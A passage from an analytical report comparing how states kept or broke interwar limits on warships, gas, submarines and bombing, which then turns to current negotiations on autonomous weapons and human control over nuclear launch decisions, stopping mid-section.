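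The *Gorizia* casts doubt on the conclusion in *Disarmament in Perspective* that the naval treaties "appear to have been honored by their signatories". The study found more violations of treaties that had elaborate inspection than of treaties that had none. Its explanation was that governments mostly kept agreements they had negotiated and evaded those imposed on them. That is probably part of the reason, but violations of the naval treaties were also much less likely to come to light, because inspectors were searching Germany and nobody was inspecting Italian cruisers.

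But the cheating was limited, because a navy that planned to lie about a ship's weight still had to build one that could pass as legal. The ships in the table exceeded their declared weight by about 10 to 30 per cent.

### Japan leaves

Japan could not have passed off its next battleships as legal under the Washington treaty, and it left the treaty before it started building them. The treaty would end for all five powers at the end of 1936 if any one of them gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline.

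Japan objected mainly to the limits on numbers. The treaty allowed it 315,000 tons of battleships, against 525,000 each for the United States and Britain. According to the 1968 study, the Japanese public had come to see this ratio as a way for the British and Americans to assert national and racial superiority. The Americans would not give up the ratio, and Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936.

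Japan left openly but kept its plans secret. Its navy had begun designing the *Yamato* in the autumn of 1934, before Japan gave notice. Builders laid the keel in November 1937, and the ship entered service in December 1941. It weighed about 63,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, which the navy officially described as 16-inch to mislead foreigners.

The remaining powers had prepared for something like this in a new London treaty, which Britain, the United States and France signed in March 1936. The copy at the National Library of New Zealand shows that it kept the 35,000-ton limit and lowered the limit on guns to 14 inches. The gun limit would return to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not joined by 1 April 1937. Another article let the parties exceed the limits on a ship's size if a country outside the treaty did so first. People called these provisions the "escalator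 clause". The treaty also required each party to report its building plans every year and to send the details of a new ship at least four months before laying the keel.

The gun limit rose in April 1937, after Japan refused to accept 14 inches. Early in 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it was not building ships above 35,000 tons. Japan would not say, so they raised the limit to 45,000. Under the clause, a refusal to answer was reason enough to act, even without proof of what Japan was building. The increase also put the *Bismarck*, which Germany finished in 1940, under the treaty powers' limit.

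Navies did not get bigger ships quickly once they were allowed to build them. Changing to larger guns would have delayed Britain's new battleships by 18 months, so Britain kept the 14-inch guns. The United States put 16-inch guns on the two ships of its *North Carolina* class, though the ships' armour could stop only 14-inch shells. The first American battleship designed for the 45,000-ton limit, the *Iowa*, entered service in February 1943, 14 months after the *Yamato*.

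The United States also wasted much of its warning time. Its fleet was below the treaty limits when Japan gave notice. The 1968 study argues that public support for disarmament kept President Roosevelt's government from threatening Japan with a naval building race, though that threat might have been its best means of persuasion. Congress waited until 1938 to authorise a fleet larger than the treaties had allowed.

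Japan gained little from building the *Yamato*. The battleship fired its main guns at enemy ships in only one battle, in October 1944, and American aircraft sank it the following April. A long building time delays a state that plans to break a limit on the weapons themselves, and it also means the weapon may be out of date by the time it is finished.

### Which weapons are offensive?

The naval treaties at least gave governments something to measure. In the spring of 1932, the disarmament conference at Geneva gave its technical commissions the vaguer task of picking out the most offensive weapons.

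The delegates mostly classed other countries' weapons as offensive and their own as defensive. In the naval commission, Britain and the United States defended the battleship and condemned the submarine, while France, which had a large submarine fleet, called submarines defensive. Japan thought aircraft carriers were especially offensive. On land, Britain wanted to ban tanks above 20 tons, and its own weighed less. France had a few tanks of about 70 tons and argued that only a machine of that size could break through permanent fortifications. Germany pointed out that the Allies had taken away its tanks, heavy guns, submarines and military aircraft in 1919 to stop it attacking anyone. It argued that, by the Allies' own reasoning, these were the offensive weapons and every country should give them up.

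Even an officer with no national interest to protect would have struggled to say which weapons were offensive. A heavy gun can destroy a frontier fort or defend one, and tanks can lead an invasion or drive one back. A submarine might be the only naval defence a poor country can afford, but it can also threaten the survival of an island that imports its food. Whether a weapon is offensive depends largely on where it is and what its owner does with it, so the commissions were trying to limit types of weapon by a distinction that depends on use. The committee on chemical weapons had an easier time because it gave up on classifying the substances and based its limit on how they were used.

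In June 1932 President Hoover tried to bypass the experts by proposing to abolish all tanks, bombers and large mobile guns. In July the conference resolved only that there should be a maximum size for tanks and heavy artillery. It left the figures for later and never agreed on them.

### The inspectors in Germany

The Allies imposed limits on Germany's weapons through the Treaty of Versailles, which cut its army to 100,000 men and forbade it tanks, submarines, military aircraft and gas. Three commissions, for the army, the navy and the air force, supervised the disarmament with about 400 Allied officers and another 1,000 staff. Article 205 of the treaty, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, let them go as often as they liked "to any point whatever in German territory". Germany had to supply documents and labour and pay the whole cost, which was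 between 29 and 38 million gold marks, depending on the source.

Germany destroyed the weapons itself while the officers watched. By the spring of 1922, according to figures that Tanner takes from the *New York Times*, it had destroyed 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns, nearly 36 million loaded shells and mines, and 13,383 aircraft. The army commission alone made 33,381 inspections between 1919 and 1927.

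But it never knew how much there had been to start with. The treaty came into force late, and by then the German army had scattered or disposed of many of its weapons. The treaty also didn't define "war material", so inspectors had to decide case by case whether something like a sporting rifle counted. German officials also obstructed the work. TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought* describes liaison officers who warned factories before inspections, and weapons that were moved secretly between depots. At a factory in Saxony, inspectors found 600 hidden barrels for 105 mm guns.

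The commission responded by paying informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of whatever they helped to find, with a maximum of 10,000 marks. The money came from funds that the German government had to advance. Tanner repeats the commission's claim to have received 20 million denunciations. That figure is hard to believe for a country of about 60 million people, but the commission evidently received many tips.

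A general inspection in the winter of 1924–25, with more than 2,000 visits, found that Germany had met the treaty's terms in 95 per cent of cases. The remaining 5 per cent included a forbidden general staff and factories that had not been properly converted to civilian work. The Allies thought these violations serious enough to delay their withdrawal from part of the Rhineland.

The most important violations took place outside Germany, where Article 205 gave the inspectors no rights. In 1922, German shipbuilders set up an office in the Netherlands that designed submarines for foreign navies, and the Germans learned from the results. Crews trained in the Netherlands, Spain and Finland. In the Soviet Union, the German army worked on tanks at Kazan and poison gas near Saratov, and trained pilots at Lipetsk. The soldiers did not tell their ministers how far this cooperation went, so even an honest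 minister could not have given the inspectors a full account.

The historian Keiger, who compares this episode with the inspections in Iraq after 1991, puts much of the blame on the inspectors' lack of their own intelligence sources. But *Disarmament in Perspective* says the commissions and the attachés had measured German violations "with remarkable accuracy". The events of December 1926 suggest that a lack of knowledge was not the main problem. That month the *Manchester Guardian* reported that the German army had been making aircraft, bombs and gas in the Soviet Union. Days later, on 12 December, the Allies agreed to withdraw the army commission. Critics of the government then raised the story in the German parliament, and the Soviet side confirmed it, but the Allies took no action, and the commission left on 31 January 1927.

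The Allies had political reasons for ending the inspections. Germany had signed the Locarno treaties in 1925, which guaranteed its western borders, and Britain in particular wanted to treat it as a partner. John Morgan, a British member of the inspection commission, later said that the inspections were given up in exchange for Locarno. Britain and France had also disagreed for years about how to punish violations. In 1921 their joint threat to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, had sped up disarmament considerably. When France and Belgium occupied it without Britain in 1923, over unpaid reparations, Germany stopped cooperating and inspections virtually ceased for almost two years.

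The inspectors still achieved a good deal. Tanner calculates that even if Germany had mobilised every man it had trained illegally in the 1920s, its army would have been smaller than France's active forces alone and would have had no heavy weapons. The commission could find and remove guns, but it could not stop engineers from thinking about the next generation. The French marshal Ferdinand Foch had also wanted to control Germany's military spending, but the treaty left this out, and Germany put the money into research.

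### Supervision for everyone

At Geneva in 1932 and 1933, France proposed that a permanent body supervise every country's armaments, with regular inspections whether or not anyone had complained. Britain's draft treaty of March 1933 would have created a weaker body, a Permanent Disarmament Commission that could investigate when one party accused another of breaking the rules.

The British were the most important opponents of regular inspection. Their armed services did not want foreigners in British factories and depots, partly because an inspector would have seen how few reserves they had. This is a good example of Scharre and Lamberth's point that openness can expose a state's weakness. The United States had also resisted international inspectors since 1919, though in May 1933 Roosevelt's delegate said the country would accept continuous supervision as part of a general agreement. *Disarmament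 in Perspective* found real enthusiasm for supervision only in France and its allies in eastern Europe, the countries with most to fear from Germany.

Germany said it would accept inspection if the same rules applied to everyone. In October 1933 Britain, France and the United States agreed on a plan that began with a trial period of about four years, in which inspectors would work while the heavily armed countries kept most of their weapons. Germany could reasonably complain that this was unequal. It left the conference on 14 October, the day Britain presented the plan, and nobody ever tried a general system of inspection. Hitler was already rearming and probably wanted a pretext to leave, so better terms might not have kept Germany there.

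### Years and hours

Germany's secret work on submarines let it build them quickly in 1935. On 18 June Britain agreed that Germany could have submarines again, and on 29 June the German navy commissioned the first, U-1. Builders had laid its keel only in February. Overcoming the ban should have taken years, but it took less than five months because Germany had already done the slow part of the work abroad.

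Japan also gained four heavy cruisers without building new hulls. It had armed the *Mogami* and its three sister ships with 6.1-inch guns, so that they counted as light cruisers. Once the treaties had lapsed, it replaced their turrets with 8-inch ones.

| What the limit covered | Kind of limit | How a state broke out | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of battleships | Type | Japan designed and built the *Yamato* | About seven years, four of them after laying the keel |
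| Number of Japanese heavy cruisers | Numbers | Japan put bigger guns on light cruisers | About a year in the dockyard for each ship |
| German submarines | Type | Germany built U-1 with the help of designs tested abroad | Under five months, after 13 years of preparation |
| Bombing of cities | Use | Governments gave existing bombers new targets | A day or less |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Use | The United States sent its commanders an order to sink on sight | Hours |

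The times for limits on use are slightly misleading, because the damage that followed an order to abandon them also depended on having enough working weapons. American torpedoes often failed to explode until late 1943, and American submarines did their worst damage to Japanese shipping after that. Germany had only 29 submarines for the Atlantic when it abandoned the rules in 1939, partly because the Treaty of Versailles had banned it from having any until 1935. The ban was therefore still protecting British merchant ships four years after it ended.

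The limits on use gave no such protection once governments dropped them. While those limits were in force, navies kept building submarines, air forces kept building bombers, and both kept training crews. In October 1939 Germany did not have 300 submarines to send into the Atlantic, but it could radio new orders to every submarine it had.

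## Which explanation of compliance fits all the cases?

Britain and Germany both had gas in their depots and aircraft to drop it, so they could have started a gas war quickly. Yet they fought each other for more than five years without using gas. In the same war, Germany abandoned the submarine rules within six weeks, and the two countries were bombing each other's cities within about a year. An explanation of compliance has to account for why the limit on gas held between them when the limits on submarines and bombing did not, and why Italy and Japan used gas against some enemies and not others.

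There are seven main possible explanations. States may give up a weapon because it has little military value, or because they fear that the enemy will retaliate with the same weapon. A rule may hold because it draws a clear line, or because commanders can obey it and still get most of the weapon's advantage. It may also hold because governments keep tight control over the people who use the weapon, because the rule is law, or because it suits what the armed services already believe about how to fight.

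### Two comparisons

Graziani used gas on the Ethiopians but not on the British in Libya, though Italy had promised both countries under the Geneva Protocol not to use it. The treaty, the wording of the rule, the Italian chain of command and the habits of the Italian army were much the same in both campaigns, so none of them explains the difference. The British, unlike the Ethiopians, could protect their troops from gas and retaliate with it.

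The war between Britain and Germany allows the opposite comparison, with the same two opponents and different weapons. Both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol and the submarine protocol, so legal status can't explain why the gas ban lasted and the submarine rules didn't. Each could bomb the other's cities or drop gas on them, so the ability to retaliate can't by itself explain why they bombed cities but didn't use gas. The weapons differed in how badly each side wanted to use them, how the rules for them were written, and what the armed services thought of them.

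The table tests all seven explanations against the three weapons.

| Explanation | Gas | Submarines | Bombing of cities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low military value | Fits partly: gas did little to troops with masks, but it worked in Ethiopia and at Ichang | Fits: Germany had no better way to cut off British trade | Fits from mid-1940, when Britain had few other ways to attack Germany |
| Fear of retaliation | Fits almost every case | Explains the failure: Germany had little shipping at sea for Britain to sink in return | Fits the first eight months, but not what followed |
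| A clear line | Fits the great powers, but the line was just as clear in Ethiopia | Fits: armed, unlit and escorted ships all raised doubts | Fits: nobody could tell a stray bomb from a deliberate one |
| Obeying without losing the weapon's advantage | Does not fit: the ban gave up the whole advantage and still held | Fits: a submarine had to surface | Fits: night bombers could not hit military objectives alone |
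| Central control | Fits, but Italian and Japanese leaders authorised gas themselves | Fits the *Athenia*, but not the orders that ended the rules | Fits the bombs on London in August 1940, but not the later campaigns |
| Legal status | Does not fit: Italy broke the treaty, and the United States held back without one | Does not fit: the rules were law | Fits: no treaty was in force |
| Military culture | Fits most armies, but not Italy's choice of victims | Fits Germany better than the United States | Fits Britain better than Germany |

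### Did states give up only useless weapons?

The legal scholar Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, lists six features of a weapon that affect whether states will accept limits on it, and puts effectiveness first. He judges effectiveness by whether a weapon can reach enemies that were previously out of reach and whether it can win wars. Aircraft and submarines could reach such enemies, and states resisted limits on them throughout the twentieth century. He thinks gas "never appeared to offer sufficient military advantage to be considered effective".

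The other features Watts lists are how new the weapon is, how widely armed forces have deployed it, whether doctors can treat the wounds by ordinary methods, how much it upsets the existing military order, and how notorious it is with the public. Submarines scored badly on these too, because they threatened Britain's naval supremacy. Watts admits that politics, timing and even personalities may matter more than the weapon's features.

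Crootof (2015), another legal scholar, asked the narrower question of what successful weapon bans have in common. She compared attempts to ban weapons from the crossbow to the blinding laser and found that a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes needless suffering, harms soldiers and civilians indiscriminately, isn't very effective, or can be replaced by other weapons. It also helps if the ban is clear and narrow, builds on earlier rules, and has the support of the public and the states that matter most. Most of the failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and had no substitute at the time.

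So far the two lists mostly agree, but they differ on gas. Crootof says that gas has proved useful in many situations, and she treats the ban as an exception to the rule that states give up only weapons that don't work. Scharre and Lamberth agree with her, pointing out that even the threat of gas makes the enemy fight in masks, which restrict vision and breathing and make it harder to aim.

Watts has the weaker case, at least for the Second World War. Some of the people deciding at the time did not consider gas ineffective. In 1944 the British Chiefs of Staff thought their bombers could strike 60 German cities with mustard gas. It is easy to call gas ineffective now because hardly anyone used it in that war.

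Crootof's point about substitutes seems a more useful explanation than effectiveness alone. By 1944 Britain could destroy German cities with high explosive and incendiary bombs, so it did not need gas. American troops had flamethrowers to use against Japanese soldiers in caves. Watts himself says such weapons were better than gas for reaching men in fortifications, because gas is slow, lingers, and can blow back on the side using it. At Ichang, by contrast, Japanese troops facing disaster had nothing else that would save them, and they used gas.

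The same idea helps explain what happened with the other two weapons. Germany's surface fleet was far too small to cut off British trade, and after the fall of France Britain had almost no way to attack Germany except bombing. To comply, each government would have had to give up its main means of attacking the other.

Scharre and Lamberth group most of these factors under desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against its horribleness. Feasibility is whether states can agree on a clear line, obey it, check on each other, and get enough countries to join. Arms control works best when both are high. The scheme is a sensible checklist, and it separates rules that nobody really wanted from rules that states wanted but could not keep. It is less good at prediction because it has no fixed way to weigh horror against military value, so anyone who already knows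 the outcome can adjust the weights to fit.

### What retaliation and law each contribute

The most ambitious test of retaliation is a statistical study by the political scientist Morrow (2009), *The Laws of War as an International Institution*. It divides each of the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991 into pairs of enemies. Each case is how one country treated one enemy on one of nine subjects, which include gas, bombing and conduct at sea. For example, one case is how France treated German prisoners in the First World War. Morrow's team scored how serious and how frequent the violations were, then sorted the cases into four levels of compliance.

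In 947 cases, Morrow found full compliance in 41 per cent, high compliance in 32 per cent, low compliance in 21 per cent and no real compliance in 6 per cent. Enemies tended to behave alike. When he matched the two sides' records on each subject, their compliance was at the same level in 580 of 1,066 cases and more than one level apart in only 76. After one side broke a rule, there was about a five-in-six chance that the other would break it within five days.

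This is good evidence that compliance depends on what the enemy does, though it doesn't prove that every second violation was a reprisal. It also can't show how often fear of retaliation prevented a first violation, because when both sides complied, they may have deterred each other, or neither may have wanted to break the rule.

Morrow found that ratifying a treaty did little by itself to make most governments comply. But when both enemies had ratified, each responded 28 to 162 per cent more strongly to the other's violations, depending on the comparison. Democracies were a partial exception to the first finding. Morrow had already reported in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) that democracies complied more with treaties they had ratified, while ratification made no difference to how other governments behaved.

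Others are more sceptical about law. In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) studied wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that signatories of the Hague or Geneva conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians. Scharre and Lamberth think a limit's legal status has little or no effect on whether it succeeds.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. In Morrow's theory, a treaty records what each side expects the other to do. That expectation lasts only if each side does better by complying when it believes the other will comply, so law can't restrain a state that has nothing to fear from breaking it. Italy and Ethiopia had both ratified the Geneva Protocol, which gave Ethiopia a stronger right to respond to a gas attack, but Ethiopia had no gas to respond with. The United States and Japan had no treaty on gas between them, but each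 learned what to expect from the other through Roosevelt's warnings and Japan's message via the Vatican.

The legal scholar Eric Posner adds a condition in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, his comment on Morrow's later book. A state might break a rule if it gains from doing so even when the enemy breaks it too. It might also break a rule that disadvantages the enemy so much that nobody could expect the enemy to comply.

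Both conditions applied to submarines. Britain lived on imports, while the British navy had driven most German merchant ships off the oceans, so Germany would gain from unrestricted submarine warfare even if Britain did the same. The United States was in much the same position against Japan, an island empire that could not supply its industries without shipping. Britain could see how badly the rules suited Germany, which is presumably one reason the Admiralty planned to arm merchant ships before the war began. Neither side could expect a clear advantage from a gas war, because both had crowded cities within range of the other's bombers.

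Morrow also looked at when states first broke the rules. The risk was highest on the first day of a war, and it fell by more than a third within ten days and by more than half within a month. He attributes this to governments wanting any advantage from breaking a rule as early as possible. The *Athenia*, the raids on Warsaw and the American submarine order all fit this pattern. On this evidence, the start of a war is more dangerous than the situation Bevan worried about in 1935, when a country is on the verge of defeat. The pattern is only an average, though, and Italy began its gas attacks in Ethiopia in the third month of the war.

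### Accidents and orders

In *Assessing Variation across Issues*, Morrow (2014) ranked the subjects by how well states complied, leaving out declarations of war. Compliance was best on gas and germ weapons, followed by ceasefires, conduct at sea and bombing. It was worse on cultural property, the wounded and prisoners, and worst on the treatment of civilians. He explains the order by how many people can break a rule on their own initiative. Any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner, but he can't use gas unless his commanders issue it. Morrow places ships and aircraft between these extremes because a ship's captain or another fairly junior officer can commit a violation.

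Violations by individuals cause harm beyond the immediate damage, because the enemy can't easily tell whether the government ordered them. Lemp's attack on the *Athenia* and the stray bombs on London both had this effect. A gas attack is much less ambiguous, because someone in authority must have supplied the gas.

But Morrow's method of counting gas overstates compliance with the ban. If the specialist histories reported no use of gas in a war, he recorded full compliance, even for countries that had no gas, on the grounds that they could have made some. For bombing, by contrast, he left out countries without air forces. The gas ban therefore scored well in many wars where neither side had gas. His category for conduct at sea also covers much more than submarines, so its high ranking is weak evidence about the submarine rules that collapsed in 1939.

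Central control also can't explain the most important breaches of the interwar limits. Governments and high commands ordered unrestricted submarine warfare, the Blitz and the British attacks on German morale. Mussolini authorised gas in Ethiopia, and Japan's Imperial Headquarters ordered its use in China. In Morrow's own figures, compliance fell to one of the two lowest levels in nearly three-fifths of cases when states ordered the violations, but in only about a third when individuals acted on their own. Tight control makes accidental breaches rarer, but it doesn't stop a government that has decided to break the rule.

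In *Which Norms Matter?*, Legro (1997) tries to explain why governments took those decisions by comparing the interwar rules on gas, submarines and bombing with what happened in the Second World War. He concluded that the culture of each armed service explained restraint better than the strength of the international rule did. Culture in this sense shapes a service's training, equipment and advice to ministers.

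Legro's argument explains several British and German decisions well. The British air force believed in bombing the enemy's homeland and was readier to begin than the German air force, which had trained mainly to support the army. German submariners saw their boats as weapons against trade. The British navy thought mostly about battleships and gave its submarines a supporting role, so it had less reason to want the rules gone. Neither army was very enthusiastic about gas, which complicated its own operations. The theory also explains why two governments that could expect the same retaliation might make different choices.

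Culture explains other cases less well. The American navy had trained its submariners mainly to attack warships, but on the first day of the war it ordered them to attack merchant ships. General Dill proposed using gas on the invasion beaches in 1940, although he led an army that supposedly disliked it. Culture also can't explain why the same Italian army used gas against one enemy but not another.

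Morrow objects instead that law helps to shape military culture. This is plausible for gas. An army whose government has promised not to use gas first will spend less time practising gas attacks, and officers who seldom practise with a weapon are unlikely to recommend it. If this happened, some of the restraint that Legro attributes to culture began with the Geneva Protocol.

### "No gas" and "some gas"

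Schelling's idea of a focal point explains why a rule's wording can matter even when nobody enforces it. Enemies at war can rarely negotiate, so each has to guess where the other will stop. "No gas" has only one meaning, while "some gas" might mean gas against soldiers but not civilians, gas only on one's own territory, or gas only after a warning. Under a "some gas" rule, each side would have to guess which version the other had in mind.

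The League's committee had seen a similar problem in 1932, when it refused to exempt tear gas because armies might mistake it for a more harmful gas. Identifying a breach matters as much as agreeing on the limit. *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof 2015) combines Crootof's list of factors with Watts's, and the combined list includes whether anyone can identify violations.

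Scharre and Lamberth generalize this, claiming that states usually keep complete bans on a weapon and break complicated rules about particular uses. They count the limits on exploding bullets, blinding lasers and gas among the successes, and those on submarines and bombing as the main failures. But the Geneva Protocol restricted only the use of gas, and Britain lawfully made more than 40,000 tons of mustard gas during the war. The record fits better if we distinguish total bans on use from conditional rules about use. On that view, a limit on use can last even when both sides keep large stocks of the weapon.

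The gas ban was conditional too, since the reservations let a country use gas if an enemy used it first. But this was a single condition, and a government had to decide only once in a war whether the enemy had met it. A submarine captain had to decide for every ship whether it was armed, in convoy or sending a radio warning, and whether its lifeboats were close enough to land. A bomber crew had to decide whether a target was military and whether they were really above it. Thousands of such decisions, many made in the dark, were bound to produce mistakes, and the enemy would then have to decide which ones were deliberate.

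Conditional rules also tend to give up more military advantage than they appear to. Article 22 let navies keep using submarines against trade, but only by a procedure that removed most of what made them dangerous. Commanders then had submarines at sea every day, with orders not to use them in the most effective way. A total ban appears to give up more, but planners can at least organise a war without the weapon.

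The Hague ban on dropping projectiles from balloons is some evidence against this. The ban was about as clear as it could be, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify its 1907 renewal, as Watts notes. Crootof suggests that the 1907 declaration might have won more support if it had covered only balloons, without including similar new methods. Countries were much less willing to give up aeroplanes than balloons.

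Scharre and Lamberth speculate that limits on submarines and aircraft might have succeeded if states had banned these weapons entirely. This is hard to accept, because governments discussed abolishing submarines at several conferences and banning all bombing at Geneva, and too many of the powers that would have had to comply did not want such bans.

Detailed rules have also sometimes held in wartime. The 1929 convention on prisoners of war had nearly a hundred articles, and Britain and Germany mostly kept to it with each other's men. Each held thousands of the other's soldiers, and neither side lost a battle by feeding prisoners properly. Scharre and Lamberth mention another exception, the long and complicated nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. These needed only two countries to agree and applied in peacetime.

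A simple rule therefore seems to help a limit survive, but it isn't enough when states strongly want to use the weapon. A total ban may also be harder to agree on. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, draws on the history of landmines to argue that the United States, China and Russia are more likely to comply with regulation than with a ban. Watts similarly finds that states sometimes refuse to ban a widely deployed weapon but accept limits on its use.

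The submarine rules partly support this. Governments dropped the total ban of 1922, and many later joined the conditional rule, but they had to give up almost nothing under it until they went to war.

### An explanation in two parts

No single explanation fits both comparisons, but two together fit fairly well. Governments kept a limit when they had another way to do the weapon's job and the enemy could make them regret breaking the limit. Gas met both conditions in the war between Britain and Germany. In Ethiopia and China, the enemy could not make the attacker regret using gas, and at Ichang the Japanese also had no alternative. Submarines met neither condition. With bombing, the enemy could always retaliate, but from the summer of 1940 Britain had hardly any other way to carry on the war against Germany.

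A clear line matters mainly because it supports the second condition. The threat of retaliation deters a government only if it expects the enemy to notice a breach and not to retaliate when there hasn't been one. Governments could reasonably expect this with gas, but with bombing each side had good reason to think the other would treat an accident as an attack.

This account is drawn from the same few cases it explains, so it is hardly surprising that it fits them. The cases cover only three weapons, and most of the evidence comes from one war. The causes are also hard to separate. With gas, fear of retaliation and low military value would usually lead to the same outcome. The one total ban covered the weapon that the great powers could most easily do without, while both conditional rules covered weapons they badly wanted. We therefore can't tell from the interwar record whether a total ban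 would have restrained a great power that thought it needed the weapon. The gas ban came closest to that test before the expected invasions of Britain in 1940 and Japan in 1945, neither of which took place.

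## Which limits on how AI is used are in force or proposed?

The strictest limits on how AI may be used are in European Union law, and they don't apply to armed forces. For military AI, governments have so far issued statements by their leaders and agreed to keep talking. Some companies have set limits too, and in 2026 Anthropic fell out with the US Defense Department over two of its own.

### Autonomous weapons: the draft text

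Diplomats usually describe an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. A group of government experts has led the work since 2017. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). The mandate left open whether that instrument would be legally binding.

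The experts worked from a draft that their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group marked its agreement on this definition as provisional because no part of the text was settled until the whole was.

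States argued at length over two words in the definition, "identify" and "lethal". India, Japan and Singapore wanted to include "identify", because otherwise the rules might cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland, Britain and most others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it. They also thought the extra word would narrow the rules too much, since the rules might then not cover a weapon that chose among targets a person had identified for it. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal", while most states feared that it would create a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage objects. Bruun and colleagues think these technical disputes reflect what each state has an interest in keeping out of the rules. Delegates did something similar in 1932 when they classed their own weapons as defensive, and the German argument about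 gas cylinders in 1915 shows how much a narrow definition can leave out.

Support has grown for two tiers of rules on autonomous weapons. The first would prohibit weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war, and the second would put limits and requirements on all the others. The first tier is close to a limit on the type of weapon. By itself it would add little, because using such weapons is already unlawful. It would be more useful if states agreed on a list of the weapons it covers, but they still disagree about that.

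The second tier depends on a phrase that the chair introduced, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most states endorsed it in 2025, and most also agreed that the amount of control the law requires depends on the circumstances. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross argued that the laws of war already implicitly require such control. The United States disagreed, calling control and judgment useful guidance on how to comply with the law but not a legal requirement in themselves. India and Israel also had reservations, partly because they were unsure whether the phrase covered the design of a weapon or only its use.

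The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. At a preparatory meeting the following week, In den Bosch listed what the states had agreed on, according to an automatic transcript published under the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He said they had agreed on a description of the weapons, a statement that the laws of war apply to them, and a requirement of human control and judgment, with some detail on how people should exercise it. They had also agreed on measures about responsibility and measures to reduce risk, the latter based on a requirement that people be able to understand what a weapon is likely to do.

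This was more than the experts had ever agreed on, but it wasn't a treaty. The report only recommended that the convention's parties endorse these elements, "without prejudging" what they would become. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia welcomed the report but said it saw no convincing case for any new restriction. It agreed that people should control these weapons, but wanted each state to decide how.

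### The November 2026 mandate

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported finishing within a year. But the parties decide by consensus, so any of the 128 can block a proposal.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal's wording changed over the week. By Thursday evening, delegations had put all its operative parts in square brackets, the usual sign of disagreement. On Friday they considered a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed to know what that was. The majority then gave up the word "protocol". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions",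 which no longer guaranteed a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the parties had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The expert group will do this in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that the parties are waiting until the drafting is finished to decide whether the result will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. At that point the United States and Russia will each have a veto again.

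The United States opposed a treaty because it preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts about a dozen opponents in all, including Israel, and 130 countries in favour. At the conference, the group recorded 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. China committed itself to very little, so its position is unclear. In September it told the preparatory meeting that it supported the "continuous development of rules" and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept.

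Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate for binding rules. Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, thinks governments that want one will now have to pursue it in another forum. A majority could write a treaty through the UN General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus, or outside the UN, as governments did with landmines in 1997. Such a treaty could be much stricter, but it wouldn't bind the United States or Russia unless they chose to join.

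Other proposals go further than the experts' text. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. He also wants to ban systems whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The first would be a fairly simple total ban, but it is also the kind of rule least likely to win consensus in Geneva.

### Nuclear launch

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, the two countries agreed for the first time that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had resisted saying so publicly until then. In October 2024, a US national security memorandum had prohibited using AI to bypass existing nuclear launch protocols.

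The official wording is narrower than the headlines. The White House said the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese government made the same point in its account. This covers only the decision itself, so an AI system could still interpret radar signals, estimate how many missiles were coming and recommend a response, leaving a president a few minutes to agree. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States, without China, had made a broader promise to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons.

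Neither promise is a treaty, and neither government that met in Lima is legally bound by what its leader affirmed there. But the two governments published matching wording, and most people would understand roughly what would count as a breach.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the possible risks of building AI into the command and control of nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it, though the United States had itself promised that humans would make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments may reject a limit drafted by other states even when they have accepted a similar one themselves.

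### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, in southern China, on 19 November 2026, while diplomats in Geneva were arguing over autonomous weapons. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on a limit for military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives his words. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

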